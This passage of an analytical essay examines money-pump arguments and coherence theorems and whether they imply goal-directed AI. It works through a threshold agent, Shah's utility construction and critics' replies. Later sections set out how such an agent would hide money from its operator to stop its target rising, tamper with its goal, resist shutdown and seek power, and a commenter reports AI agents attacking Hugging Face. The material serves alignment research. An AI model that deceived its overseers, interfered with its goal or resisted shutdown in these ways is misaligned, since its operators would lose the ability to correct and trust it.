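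Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks this isn't enough to justify her choices. Dreier's idea was that the special relation behind the cycle should explain the choices, and in Alanis's case that relation is between Rome and home.

A defender of Dreier could answer that both women need a different redescription. If we split Rome instead of home, Mauricette's order becomes Rome without homesickness, mountaineering, home, and Rome with homesickness. We then test whether she would rather be in Rome without homesickness than at home, and presumably she would. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to examine many impossible pairs before they could call themselves rational, and that they still couldn't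 use the test to explain which objects they are choosing between. His second objection seems right, because we can use Dreier's test to check a proposed split, but we first need some reason to propose it.

Filipović objects that the test is too weak. Herb, who likes Fiat only when the alternative is Renault, can easily have the required non-practical preferences. He may prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen and to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". His choices remain circular, and we could add suitable preferences to any other cycle. The test therefore excludes people who lack these preferences, but it gives no grounds for criticizing people who have them. To exclude Herb because something is wrong with his preferences, we need an outside standard such as Broome's justifiers.

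For the threshold agent, the test is useful even if it is weak. The redescribed order ranks a sure 59 with a threshold of 50 above a sure 59 with a threshold of 100. The myopic agent does not have this preference. While its threshold is 50, it values both options at 1.059, because it ignores what its threshold will be later. Once its threshold is 100, it values both at 0.059. The end-point agent values the first option at 1.059 and the second at 0.059, so it passes the test and the myopic agent does not.

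### When outcomes are whole histories

In his book on designing AI systems, Hibbard models an agent as exchanging actions and observations with its environment. He says that the most general definition of an outcome is the whole history of this exchange, since that is all the information the agent has. Under this definition, two different actions can never lead to the same outcome. For example, once the threshold agent has responded to the trader's first offer, every later history shows whether it accepted or refused.

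To see how this affects independence, consider a test that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version that Bradley and Stefánsson use, each option pays according to which of 100 tickets someone draws:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| B | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| C | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| D | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

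Many people prefer B to A, but C to D. The second pair differs from the first only in what both options pay on tickets 35 to 100, so these preferences violate independence, as the earlier choices between $1 million and $3 million did.

If outcomes are histories, "£2,400 after choosing A" and "£2,400 after choosing B" are different outcomes that a person could value differently, so the two options in a pair no longer have a common outcome. Independence still applies to imaginary lotteries that share a history as a prize, but an agent choosing between two actions never faces such lotteries. Independence therefore rules out few of the choices the agent can make.

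Hibbard concludes that an agent can still decide what to do when its preferences violate independence. Violating transitivity can prevent a decision, because an agent with cyclic preferences among three actions may have no best action. He adds that if an agent violates independence or continuity, its decisions may change in unintuitive ways as its probability estimates change.

He also describes a way to get all four axioms. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences among a countable set of histories, we can give the histories utilities and then define the agent's preferences among lotteries by expected utility. But this does not derive the agent's attitudes to risk from anything it prefers. If it ranks three histories, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 represent the ranking as well as 0, 1 and 10 do. An even chance of the best or the worst history has the same expected utility as the middle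 history on the first scale, and five times as much on the second.

Including actions in outcomes also weakens the requirement that preferences about means fit preferences about ends, which moderate Humeans accept, according to Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). If an agent prefers the result of one action to the result of another, and doesn't care about the actions themselves, it is irrational for the agent to prefer the second action. But when every outcome contains the action that led to it, we can always say that the agent did care about the action.

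### Risk, fairness and what might have been

Philosophers disagree about whether redescription can account for every reasonable preference that seems to violate expected utility. Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that it can't. A person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst result or how widely its results are spread, without thinking that any single result is worse because it came from a risky gamble. Redescribing the results would then misrepresent what the person cares about.

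In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst result plus each possible improvement on that result multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the person gives less weight to improvements that she may not get. Suppose her utility equals the money she receives and r(p) is p^1.2. Allais's options A, B, C and D are then worth about 2,398, 2,400, 661 and 658, so she prefers B to A and C to D.

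Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, provided that outcomes include the option they came from. In the running example, the gamble L pays 120 or 0 with equal chance, and the person just described values it at about 52.2, not 60. Expected utility theory can give the same value if we subtract 7.8 from the utility of each result. "120 from L" is then worth 112.2 and "0 from L" is worth −7.8, and their average is 52.2.

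Both theories recommend that she take 60 for certain over L, but they differ over whether winning 120 is worth less to her because it came from L. Buchak can say that it is as good as any other 120, while on the redescribed account it is worth less. No choice can settle this directly, because she can't exchange "120 from L" for "115 that was certain all along". The preference in dispute is non-practical, so we have to rely on what she says about her reasons or on how plausible each explanation is.

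Bradley and Stefánsson think Buchak's theory leaves out an important kind of preference. In their example, based on work by Peter Diamond, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with an equal claim to it. Like the mother with one treat and two children, many people would rather toss a coin than choose. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility can't represent this preference, because an average of two numbers can't be greater than both. Buchak's formula can't represent it either, since it never gives a gamble a higher value than its best prize.

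Their solution is to include what would have happened as well as what did. If the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, it matters whether Ann would have received it on tails. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if the other patient would have received the kidney had the coin landed differently, and 0 if the same patient would have received it either way. Then tossing the coin is worth 1, and giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 0. They treat the regret behind Allais's choices the same way.

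Bradley and Stefánsson build these outcomes into Jeffrey's decision theory, which reduces the problem of impossible mixtures. Jeffrey's theory uses the probabilities that the agent gives to propositions, and doesn't require us to attach any probability we like to any outcome. It assigns no value to propositions with probability zero. Its main axiom, averaging, says that if X and Y can't both be true, the agent must rank "X or Y" no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse.

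They describe the result as an alternative to expected utility, which they define more narrowly than Pettigrew's redescription does. On their definition, the value of an option is a weighted average of the values of its consequences, and what would have happened in other circumstances makes no difference. They show that expected utility in this sense also requires some implausible beliefs, because what would happen in one case must be independent of what would happen in another. If you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, and you learn that you would win by opening the box you have not chosen, you can infer that you will lose by opening the one you chose. For this reason, among others, they conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility in this sense.

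Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) apply a similar idea to risk in *How Valuable are Chances?* They argue that a person may care about the chances she faced even after she knows what happened. Their example is a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but thinks a climb is worthwhile only if it is dangerous. She would value a simulated climb much less, even if it were just as exciting. They therefore define an outcome as a pair consisting of what happens and the chances of everything that could have happened. They leave open which events and chances can occur together, since this depends on what chances are.

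They present this as a principled redescription that avoids making decision theory trivial, because people often do care about chances. But each lottery has its own set of chances, so we can still fit any ranking of lotteries by choosing suitable values for the pairs. The averaging axiom imposes a restriction when the agent doesn't know which lottery it has. If a sealed envelope contains either a contract for a guaranteed 60 or a contract for L, the agent must not value the envelope above both contracts or below both.

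The envelope also helps with the path description. An agent can be unsure whether the envelope contains the certain 60, even though the contract itself involves no chance. The agent can therefore assign a probability of one half to "60, held as a certainty", provided that this probability is part of the agent's beliefs and not part of the outcome.

### Paying to hold a threshold down

The threshold agent is easier to defend if someone can change the threshold without changing anything else. Suppose the end-point agent holds a sure 59 and its threshold is about to rise from 50 to 100. There will be no more trades, but an engineer offers to keep the threshold at 50 for a fee.

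If the agent refuses, it ends with 59 and a threshold of 100, which is worth 0.059. If it pays 9, it ends with 50 and a threshold of 50, which is worth 1.05. So it would pay up to 9 for the engineer's help, which can matter for safety if the agent is an AI system. It would not pay 10, because 49 is below both thresholds and is worth 0.049.

The myopic agent would pay nothing, because it gives no weight to its later threshold and the fee would leave it with less money. If the engineer waits until the threshold has risen and then offers to lower it, the agent still refuses, because judged by a threshold of 100, the fee only makes it poorer. The preference that Dreier's test could previously examine only in imagination is now practical, and the two agents differ in it.

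Further trades must be ruled out because the agent that paid the trader to stay away would also pay 9 to keep its threshold at 50 if it expected the trader to offer L again. That agent looks ahead but judges everything by today's threshold, so it cares about the threshold only because of the trade that would follow. Without the trade, it pays nothing, while the end-point agent still pays 9.

The engineer's offer reveals only roughly how much the agent cares about its threshold, because the agent's utility jumps sharply at 50. Even if the higher threshold were worth an extra 0.9 to the agent, it would still pay 9, since 59 with a threshold of 100 would be worth 0.959. A lottery can measure this more precisely. Suppose the engineer can set the threshold at any level and offers the agent a choice between a sure 59 with a threshold of 100 and a lottery that gives 59 with probability q and nothing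 otherwise, with a threshold of 50 whether the agent wins or loses.

The lottery is worth 1.059q. If the agent does not value having a higher threshold, it is indifferent when q is about 5.6%, because 0.059 divided by 1.059 is about 0.056. If having the higher threshold is worth an extra 0.003, as for the ambition-valuing agent in the earlier example, it is indifferent at about 5.9%. Its choices can thus reveal how it compares outcomes with different thresholds, which its choices at a single threshold did not determine.

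These measurements are possible because the engineer can set the threshold and the money independently. If the threshold always rises when the agent secures 50, and nobody can prevent it, the agent can never choose to keep a sure 59 with a threshold of 50. It may still have a preference for that outcome, but we would need evidence other than its choices to know.

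## Every policy maximises some utility over histories

Some AI safety researchers have used money-pump arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will choose by expected utility, because a very capable system wouldn't let anyone exploit it. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replies that this conclusion is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. His construction also works for the agent with the moving threshold. His critics have therefore looked for conditions to add to the axioms so that they exclude some behaviour.

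### From exploitation to danger

Shah opposes an argument with roughly these steps:

1. An agent that violates the axioms follows a dominated strategy. Some other strategy would never do worse and, in at least one situation, would be certain to do better.
2. If we could notice such a failure in a system much more intelligent than we are, the system could notice it too, and would correct it if that were worth the trouble.
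3. So a highly intelligent system will look to us like an agent that maximises expected utility.
4. Such agents are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.

The first step is open to dispute, partly because some philosophers deny that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. But Shah focuses on the move from the third step to the fourth. He thinks the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour. He relies on intuition instead of defining the term, but it roughly means behaviour that seems aimed at some result. A system that competently pursues a goal has reason to gather computing power and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

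The usual source for this worry is Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Shah points out that Omohundro starts with systems that have goals and concludes that they will come to maximise a utility function. The argument above needs the opposite inference, from maximising a utility function to having a goal.

Shah also gives an example of a slightly wrong utility function that does no great harm. It assigns 1 to some histories of the universe and 0 to the rest, and by mistake assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. An agent that maximises this function might make him stub his toe, but the mistake wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The fourth step is plausible only for functions that get some broad matter wrong, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality.

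### Shah's construction

A policy is a complete rule for behaviour, which specifies what an agent does after every possible history h of observations and actions. For any policy, Shah defines:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The agent receives this utility at every step. By following its policy it gets 1 each time, and it could not get more.

To apply this to the pumped agent, suppose the trader makes exactly two offers. Each time he offers whichever of S and L the agent doesn't hold, for a fee of 1. If the agent turned down S the first time, its threshold would stay at 50 and it would accept S the second time. So its policy is to swap whenever it can. The table compares this policy with always refusing.

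| First offer | Second offer | Holding at the end | Total utility for the pumped agent | Total utility for the agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swaps | swaps | L minus 2 | 2 | 0 |
| swaps | refuses | 59 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| refuses | swaps | 59 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| refuses | refuses | L | 0 | 2 |

The pumped agent pays 2 for nothing and the other agent keeps its money, yet both get the highest utility available to them. As with the policy description, neither agent could use its utility function to decide what to do.

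The construction needs a small change if an agent can end the sequence of choices. Suppose the agent's policy is to swap twice and then leave, which earns it 3. If it stayed instead, it would get nothing for that choice, but it might then get 1 for each of two further choices that followed its policy, for a total of 4, so leaving would no longer be best. A commenter on Shah's post, who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction, suggested giving the agent 0 at every later step once it has departed from its policy. Staying would then earn a total of 2, less than the 3 for leaving. Shah replied that he had assumed an endless sequence, in which case either version works.

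Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content because, as Shah explains, most of its axioms concern probabilities. If each action leads to one known history, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of histories. We can always supply one by ranking the history the agent chose above those it could have chosen instead.

Shah gives stranger examples than the threshold agent: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table filled in at random. None of them seems to have a goal, yet each maximises its own version of U. Nobody can exploit them in any obvious sense either, since it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them.

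Shah thinks these agents could be intelligent, at least in principle. The robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately without affecting its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but his claim is only that intelligence by itself doesn't imply goals, and that doesn't depend on what people choose to build. He later wrote that we probably will build goal-directed systems, and that his purpose was to show that the theorems are not the reason to expect them.

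Shah later acknowledged that Dreier's 1996 article contains basically all the technical content of his own post. Dreier was writing about people, and we can always count a person's options on different occasions as different alternatives. Shah notes that this is the same move as replacing states of the world with histories. Broome's objection about redescription therefore applies to machines as well as people.

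### States of the world

An obvious remedy is to define utility only on states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time. A commenter on Shah's post suggested that people making the original argument have this in mind, since their examples of circular preferences would otherwise not be circular. For example, an agent might keep paying to move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If the utility of a state may depend on the time, B can be best at times 1, 4 and 7, C at 2, 5 and 8, and A at 3, 6 and 9, so the agent is always paying for an improvement.

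Shah agreed, but replied that the theorem applies to any set of outcomes we choose. Restricting it to states is a further assumption, supported by intuition rather than mathematics. He also doubted that the restriction would be enough, unless the states are very coarse and record only features that people care about.

The running example shows why he is right to doubt it. The agent stores its threshold, so a full snapshot of the world at the end of trading includes the threshold. The end-point description, which gives 59 a different value at each threshold, is therefore already a utility function over states. If the trader keeps a ledger, the snapshot also includes a list of every swap. We can assign 1 to the states in which the ledger shows two swaps and 0 to all others, and the pumped agent again gets the highest possible utility. A snapshot with good enough records is as detailed as a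 history.

Coarse states do exclude the pumped agent. If a state consists only of the agent's money and its claims to money, and more money is better, then L minus 2 is worse than L. But coarse states also exclude preferences that seem reasonable. The mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets the treat cares how the treat was allocated, and a state that records only who has it leaves this out. Shah also complains in his post that a utility function over snapshots can't capture everything we are interested in.

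The commenter who wanted utility defined over states also proposed a less severe restriction. An agent's utility could depend on its history, but only through how long it spends in each state, with each additional period in a given state adding the same amount. This rules out the agent that pays to cycle from A to B to C and back to A. If one of the three states is best, the agent should stay there, and if all three are equally good, it shouldn't pay to move.

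However, this restriction doesn't exclude the round trip from L to 59 and back. The path scores already value time spent in states where the agent meets its threshold. If meeting the threshold is a permitted feature of a state, the round trip is still better than keeping L, but if only money is permitted, the round trip is a mistake. So the restriction on how utility adds up over time has some effect, but the result for the threshold agent depends on which features of a state may count.

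### What the agent would do in other circumstances

Another critic of Shah's post objected that it is badly misleading to say "all behavior can be rationalized as EU [expected utility] maximization". The critic argued that the theorems connect some notion of resources and outcomes with maximising expected utility, and are trivial only if that notion is. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited resources to use efficiently, so we could learn something about it from a theorem about efficient use, or find that the theorem is false of it. The critic added that Shah's construction works less well once we specify everything a system would do in circumstances it doesn't face, and that we can often find this out.

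Shah granted that with this information the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is no longer vacuous. It is not obvious why, since his function already covers what the agent would do after every possible history. If the trader offers the round trip as a package and the myopic agent refuses it, we assign 1 to refusing the package after that offer. More evidence of this kind would only add more assignments like this one.

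The information helps if the agent can choose among the same histories in more than one way. Suppose that before trading begins, the agent can appoint one of two brokers to deal with the trader, one who always swaps and one who always refuses. According to the function in the table, the history with two swaps is worth 2 to the pumped agent and the history with none is worth 0, so it should appoint the broker who swaps. But the myopic agent would judge the brokers by its present threshold, which makes L slightly better than L minus 2. It would therefore appoint the broker who refuses, contrary to the function that fits all its trades.

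We could save the function by including the choice of broker in the history and assigning 1 to whatever the agent chose. But then we would give up the claim that the agent values a series of trades for what happens in it. An agent that values histories for what they contain must rank them the same way whether it makes the trades itself or selects someone else to make them, unless it also cares who does the trading. Tests like this can refute a proposed utility function as long as we can't change the function after each test.

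Shah didn't think his concession affected his main point. The argument he was attacking concerns advanced AI in general and assumes only that a system is intelligent. We can't test how such a system would choose a broker, because nobody has specified the system. He didn't object to applying the theorems to a particular system that we know more about, including which resources matter to it only as a means to something else.

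### Goals as short descriptions

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) accepts Shah's construction but thinks it overlooks a connection between utility and goals. It may always be possible to describe a system as maximising expected utility, but that description is only sometimes useful. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if describing it this way is the best way to predict what it does.

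"Best" can mean least work for the person making the prediction. To predict a chess program's next move, it is usually much quicker to ask what move you would make in its position if you wanted to win than to work through its source code by hand, though the answer may be a little less accurate.

The other meaning is shortest. Suppose we have to write a program that predicts the twitching robot. One option prints "twitch" again and again. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, assigns utility 1 to the consequences of what the robot actually does and 0 to all others, and selects the movement with the highest expected utility. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. A program's length depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount.

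Shah's function does badly by this standard. In a later comment, he described the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. Listing the agent's choice from each pair of N outcomes takes N(N − 1)/2 entries, or 45 for ten outcomes. If its choices are transitive, a ranking with N entries is enough. Allowing gambles makes the options infinite, but N numbers are still enough if the agent satisfies the axioms. U(h, a) saves nothing, because it has a number for every action after every history, which is as much information as the policy contains.

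The threshold agent, by contrast, has a description far shorter than a list of its responses to every offer the trader could make. We can predict all its swaps from the formula for V, the two thresholds, and the rule that the threshold rises once the agent secures 50. This description refers to something like a goal, but it doesn't describe an agent that maximises one utility function over histories, because the function changes when the threshold rises. The end-point function is just as short, but we would wrongly predict from it that the agent will refuse the first swap.

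So the test excludes the twitching robot but not the pumped agent. Fernandez allows for this, since whether a system seems goal-directed may not depend on the exact form of expected utility. It may be enough that the system has something like preferences and a fairly accurate model of the world. That seems a sensible account of goals, but it weakens the link with the axioms, because an agent can have a goal in this sense and still go round in a circle.

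Shah replied that he had suggested a similar account of goal-directedness, but that it proves too much as an argument about danger. He said that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, predict a laptop best by treating it as though it wanted something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. His example counts against the test based on which description is easiest for a particular person to use, but much less against the test based on the shortest program, which doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about laptops. Another commenter answered that a mouse has goals too, and that danger should increase with how powerful an optimiser the system is under its best description.

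Someone else raised a practical difficulty. To find out whether a proposed AI system can be described briefly in terms of a goal, we would have to work out how it behaves or examine how it is built. If we could do that, we could probably find out directly whether it would deceive us, without first deciding whether it maximises expected utility.

### Pressure towards coherence

All these restrictions are attempts to find behaviour that the axioms forbid. Grace argues that the axioms can be informative without forbidding anything. Shah's conclusion concerns logical implication, but predicting what AI systems will be like requires knowing which kinds of behaviour are more probable. The fact that twitching is consistent with coherence shows only that its probability isn't zero.

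She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can describe as coherent from an agent that is internally coherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it is actually driven by preferences for having a membership, having a better one, and saving money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money that it prefers to keep, even if some other utility function fits its purchases.

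Grace anticipates the objection that "preferences" are only a summary of behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a quiet conversation. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect only the second to drive off once the couple settles their disagreement. Similarly, the mechanisms that produce an agent's behaviour can conflict, and the conflict can lead to different behaviour later.

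Grace thinks incoherence could create pressure for change in three ways. The agent may have a reason to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may favour making it more coherent, and coherent agents may do better in competition. She expects reform to leave an agent close to where it began, but with less conflict. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably end up valuing it at about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. She also thinks reform will usually make agents more goal-directed, because a less conflicted agent wastes less effort.

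AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself without outside help: it must be able to detect the problem, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of loss must move it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. The third condition can fail, because an agent that notices it has lost money through a series of exchanges, each of them good, might conclude that losing the money was good.

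The threshold agent may well fail these conditions. By its own measure, each of the two swaps looks like a gain of 0.499, while the whole round trip loses it 0.002. To detect the problem, it has to compare its first and last holdings using a single threshold, which it never does when it considers an offer. Even if it did, it would have to weigh the losses that coherence would prevent against the resources needed to become coherent, and a loss of 0.002 might not justify a redesign. Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) likewise rejects the simple argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility because it will avoid exploitation.

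If the agent did reform, it could do so in several ways. If it fixed its threshold at 50, it would swap once and keep the 59. If it fixed the threshold at 100, or learned to forecast its threshold and judge each offer by where it leads, it would keep L. If it came to value each period of meeting its threshold, it would go on making both swaps and consider the 2 well spent. Each of these changes is small and would make the agent coherent. Grace's hypothesis that a reformed agent stays close to its starting point therefore doesn't determine what this one would do, although it does make twitching unlikely.

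Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people are still incoherent about Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but adds that computers have sometimes quickly done what took evolution that long. The pressure also doesn't obviously apply to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. Her argument works best for systems that already want something fairly ordinary, such as money or clicks, but want it inconsistently.

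### What training rewards

In 2026, a commenter on Shah's post argued that Shah's construction misses the point of the original argument. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which adjusts an AI system so that it more often takes the kinds of action that earned a high score. If they score the system by later results, a strategy that pays to trade fruit in a circle will do worse than one that keeps the fruit it has. We can describe the first strategy as an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove any such preference. The commenter thought natural selection had done the same to animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

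The commenter also cited the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The commenter thinks the agents could not have succeeded if their training had given them arbitrary preferences about each local decision. The attack is good evidence that training can produce systems whose many small actions add up to a result. It is weaker evidence that such systems have one utility function, since the threshold agent can pursue each of its targets effectively and still pay to go in a circle.

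Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that we have to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will do the dangerous things people fear. Shah's point was that the second part is not enough. Reinforcement learning may well supply the missing reason, especially when developers train systems on tasks whose results a program can check. But this is a prediction about what developers will do and what their training will produce, and coherence theorems do not imply it.

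The reply gave the example of a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care how much pretend money they end up with. They want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 and 666. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes, even though the pupils are satisfying their preferences. A third participant objected that such pupils would soon run out of money, and that players with coherent strategies would then make most of the trades. This is Grace's argument from competition, which works if somebody in the room wants the money and those who run out of it can no longer affect the prices.

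A calculation with the running example supports the commenter who wanted the extra premise. Suppose we train an agent to deal with the trader who offers S for L and then L for S, and reward it with the money it has at the end. Keeping L earns 60 on average, swapping once earns 59 and swapping twice earns 58, so training favours keeping L, but only weakly. The gamble pays 120 or 0, so each result is about 60 above or below the average. With a separate coin toss for every trial, we would need about 7,200 trials of each strategy before the expected difference of 2 between keeping L and swapping twice was twice its standard error. If the pump took 20 instead, about 72 trials of each would be enough.

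If we instead reward the agent with its path score, training favours the round trip. If we grade each trade separately, by the threshold in force when the agent makes it, each swap scores higher than refusing it, so training would produce the myopic agent that the trader can exploit. Reinforcement learning removes circular trades only if making them lowers the agent's score.

### What the axioms exclude

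Shah's construction shows that the four axioms exclude no behaviour if an outcome may be any history, including the agent's own actions. The axioms still exclude some patterns of preference among histories, including preferences that no choice could reveal. To exclude any behaviour, we have to add a claim about what the agent values. The following table shows how much each such claim adds in the trader case, if the agent knows what the trader will offer and how its own threshold will move.

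| What the agent values | What it may do without violating the axioms |
|---|---|
| Any feature of its history | keep L, swap once or swap twice |
| Only money, and more is better | keep L or swap once |
| Only money, in proportion to the amount | keep L |
| Money and the final threshold, with the end-point scores | keep L |
| Meeting its threshold in each period, with the path scores | swap twice |

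The second row already excludes the pump, because keeping L dominates swapping twice. It still allows the agent to take 59 for certain, since a person who dislikes risk might reasonably prefer that to an even chance of 120. In the last row, the axioms exclude keeping L, the choice that critics of a moving threshold recommend. If an agent with the path scores turned down both offers, it would be acting against its own preferences.

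We can infer what an agent values from what its training rewarded only if training produced an agent that values what we rewarded. An agent trained on its final sum of money may come to care about money, or it may merely learn to refuse swaps of the kind it met in training. Either agent would keep L when this trader calls, but only the one that cares about money would accept a profitable swap from a new trader.

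## What the reply means for an AI with a bounded goal

Some researchers would like to give AI systems goals that can be completed, such as "earn at least 50 units" rather than "earn as much as possible". *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a common reason for avoiding open-ended goals, which is that a system that maximises a badly chosen measure may score highly in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. But a bounded target can easily start to move. The operator may raise it each time the system succeeds, or the system may learn during training to keep aiming higher.

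A moving threshold can be written as a coherent preference, so the designer need not worry that the movement alone makes the goal inconsistent. She still has to ask whether a more capable version of the system would keep the goal, and whether the goal limits what the system does. The answers depend on which description fits the system, and some ways of making the system consistent also make it harder to control.

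### Interfering with the threshold

Suppose an operator raises the threshold from 50 to 100 when she sees that the agent has secured 50. An end-point agent with a sure 59 scores 1.059 if the threshold stays at 50 and 0.059 if it rises. As we saw, it would pay to hold the threshold down, but hiding the money may be cheaper. Suppose the operator confiscates everything if she finds out, leaving the agent with a score of 0. Even with a nine-in-ten chance of discovery, hiding the money gives an expected score of about 0.106, compared with 0.059 if the operator sees the money and raises the threshold, so the agent hides it.

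Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the general problem. They consider a system whose reward R depends on the state of the world s and on a context c, such as the user's current instruction. If the system cares about its rewards in every context, its utility over a whole history is

U = Σ R(s(t), c(t))

Such a system has an incentive to get into contexts where it scores well and stay in them. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. The threshold is also a context, so the function that removed the cycle in the agent's preferences also gives the agent a reason to prefer one threshold to the other.

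One remedy is to balance the utilities so that the agent doesn't care which context it is in. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) considers this nearly impossible in the related case of an AI that should not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Even a perfect balance has an odd effect on the threshold agent. Suppose that whenever its threshold rises, the agent receives a bonus equal to the best score it could have reached with the old threshold minus the best it can reach with the new one. When it holds 59 and the trader is about to offer L, these scores are 1.059 and 0.558, so the bonus is 0.501. Because the bonus makes up for the loss, the agent now has no reason to hide its money.

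But the first swap now leads to a total of 0.558 + 0.501 = 1.059, compared with 0.560 for keeping L, so the agent accepts it. Once the threshold has risen, the bonus is the same whatever the agent does next, so it accepts the second swap too. It makes the same trades as the myopic agent, because being indifferent to changes in its threshold makes it plan as if the threshold will never change. Its preferences are coherent, since the bonus is part of the history it values. The operator may well think it's worth losing 2 to a trader to have an agent that doesn't deceive her.

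Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. Their agent ranks two histories only if the same contexts apply at the same times in both. It has no preference between 59 with a threshold of 50 and 59 with a threshold of 100, so it has no reliable tendency to bring about either. They admit that it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale. Their agent might also make the round trip. Keeping L leaves the threshold at 50 and trading raises it, so the agent can't compare the two histories, and its preferences give it no reason to keep the 2.

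These results have a common cause. In the running example, an agent that refuses the first swap does so because it expects the higher threshold to lead to something it doesn't want, so it also has a reason to stop the threshold from rising.

### Staying in operation

The path agent is coherent too, and it knowingly gives up resources, since it would pay up to 20 for the round trip. A designer who wants it to save money has to change what it values, because it has no inconsistency to fix.

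The agent also has a reason to interfere with its threshold. If the threshold stayed at 50, the agent could take the 59 and keep it, for a total of 2.059. Because the threshold rises, the agent can get at most 1.558.

The path agent also has a reason to keep running. Every further period in which it meets its threshold adds 1 to its total, as much as 1,000 units of money would. Its goal is bounded within each period, but nothing so far bounds the number of periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat shutdown as a switch to a context that never delivers reward, as it would be for this agent. They also point out that a time-bounded utility function gives an agent no incentive to keep operating after the time limit. If the designer counts only two periods, the agent gains nothing from a third, but it may still resist shutdown during the first two.

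The policy description doesn't help a designer, because she can fill it in only after seeing what the system does. If a new trader makes an offer she has never tested, the description gives her no reason to expect the system to accept or refuse it.

### Bounded utility and unbounded effort

An agent that wants at least 50 may still do a lot to make sure it gets it. In the running example, raising the probability of meeting the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the agent's score, which is worth 9 units of money. Raising it again to 0.9999 is worth 0.9 units. If each improvement costs 1 unit, and the agent can pay without falling below its threshold, it buys the first but not the second.

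So the agent stops only because it cares about money. If we reduce the weight on money from 0.001 to 0.00001 per unit, the two improvements are worth 900 and 90, and the agent buys both. With no weight on money, it would buy every improvement on offer. The same is true of any other resource to which the agent gives no weight, including those that belong to other people.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells Marvin Minsky's example of an AI that has to prove a single mathematical conjecture. Although this goal is very limited and a proof would complete it, the AI turns the whole planet into computing hardware, because leaving any of it to people would lower the probability of finding a proof.

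Turner argues that the example is not special. For agents that move between states of an environment, he proves that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. He extends the result to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making. The theorems show that a designer can't assume a system is safe just because its utility has an upper limit. They don't show how likely a given system is to seek power, because the theorems are about most reward functions and training may not produce typical ones.

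His own remedy, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. This discourages side effects that the main goal ignores. In his experiments, it made agents more careful even when he chose the other goals at random.

Only part of the agent's score in the running example is bounded. Meeting the threshold adds at most 1, but the money term has no limit. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 2 million units is worth 2, twice as much as meeting the threshold for certain. If we capped the money term by counting money only up to 120, say, an agent guaranteed more than 120 would no longer mind paying small fees. A trader could then take it through the same cycle of trades until it was down to 120, and the agent would not count this as a loss. The small concern for money that makes the money pump a mistake by the agent's own standards also stops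 its goal from ever being completely satisfied.

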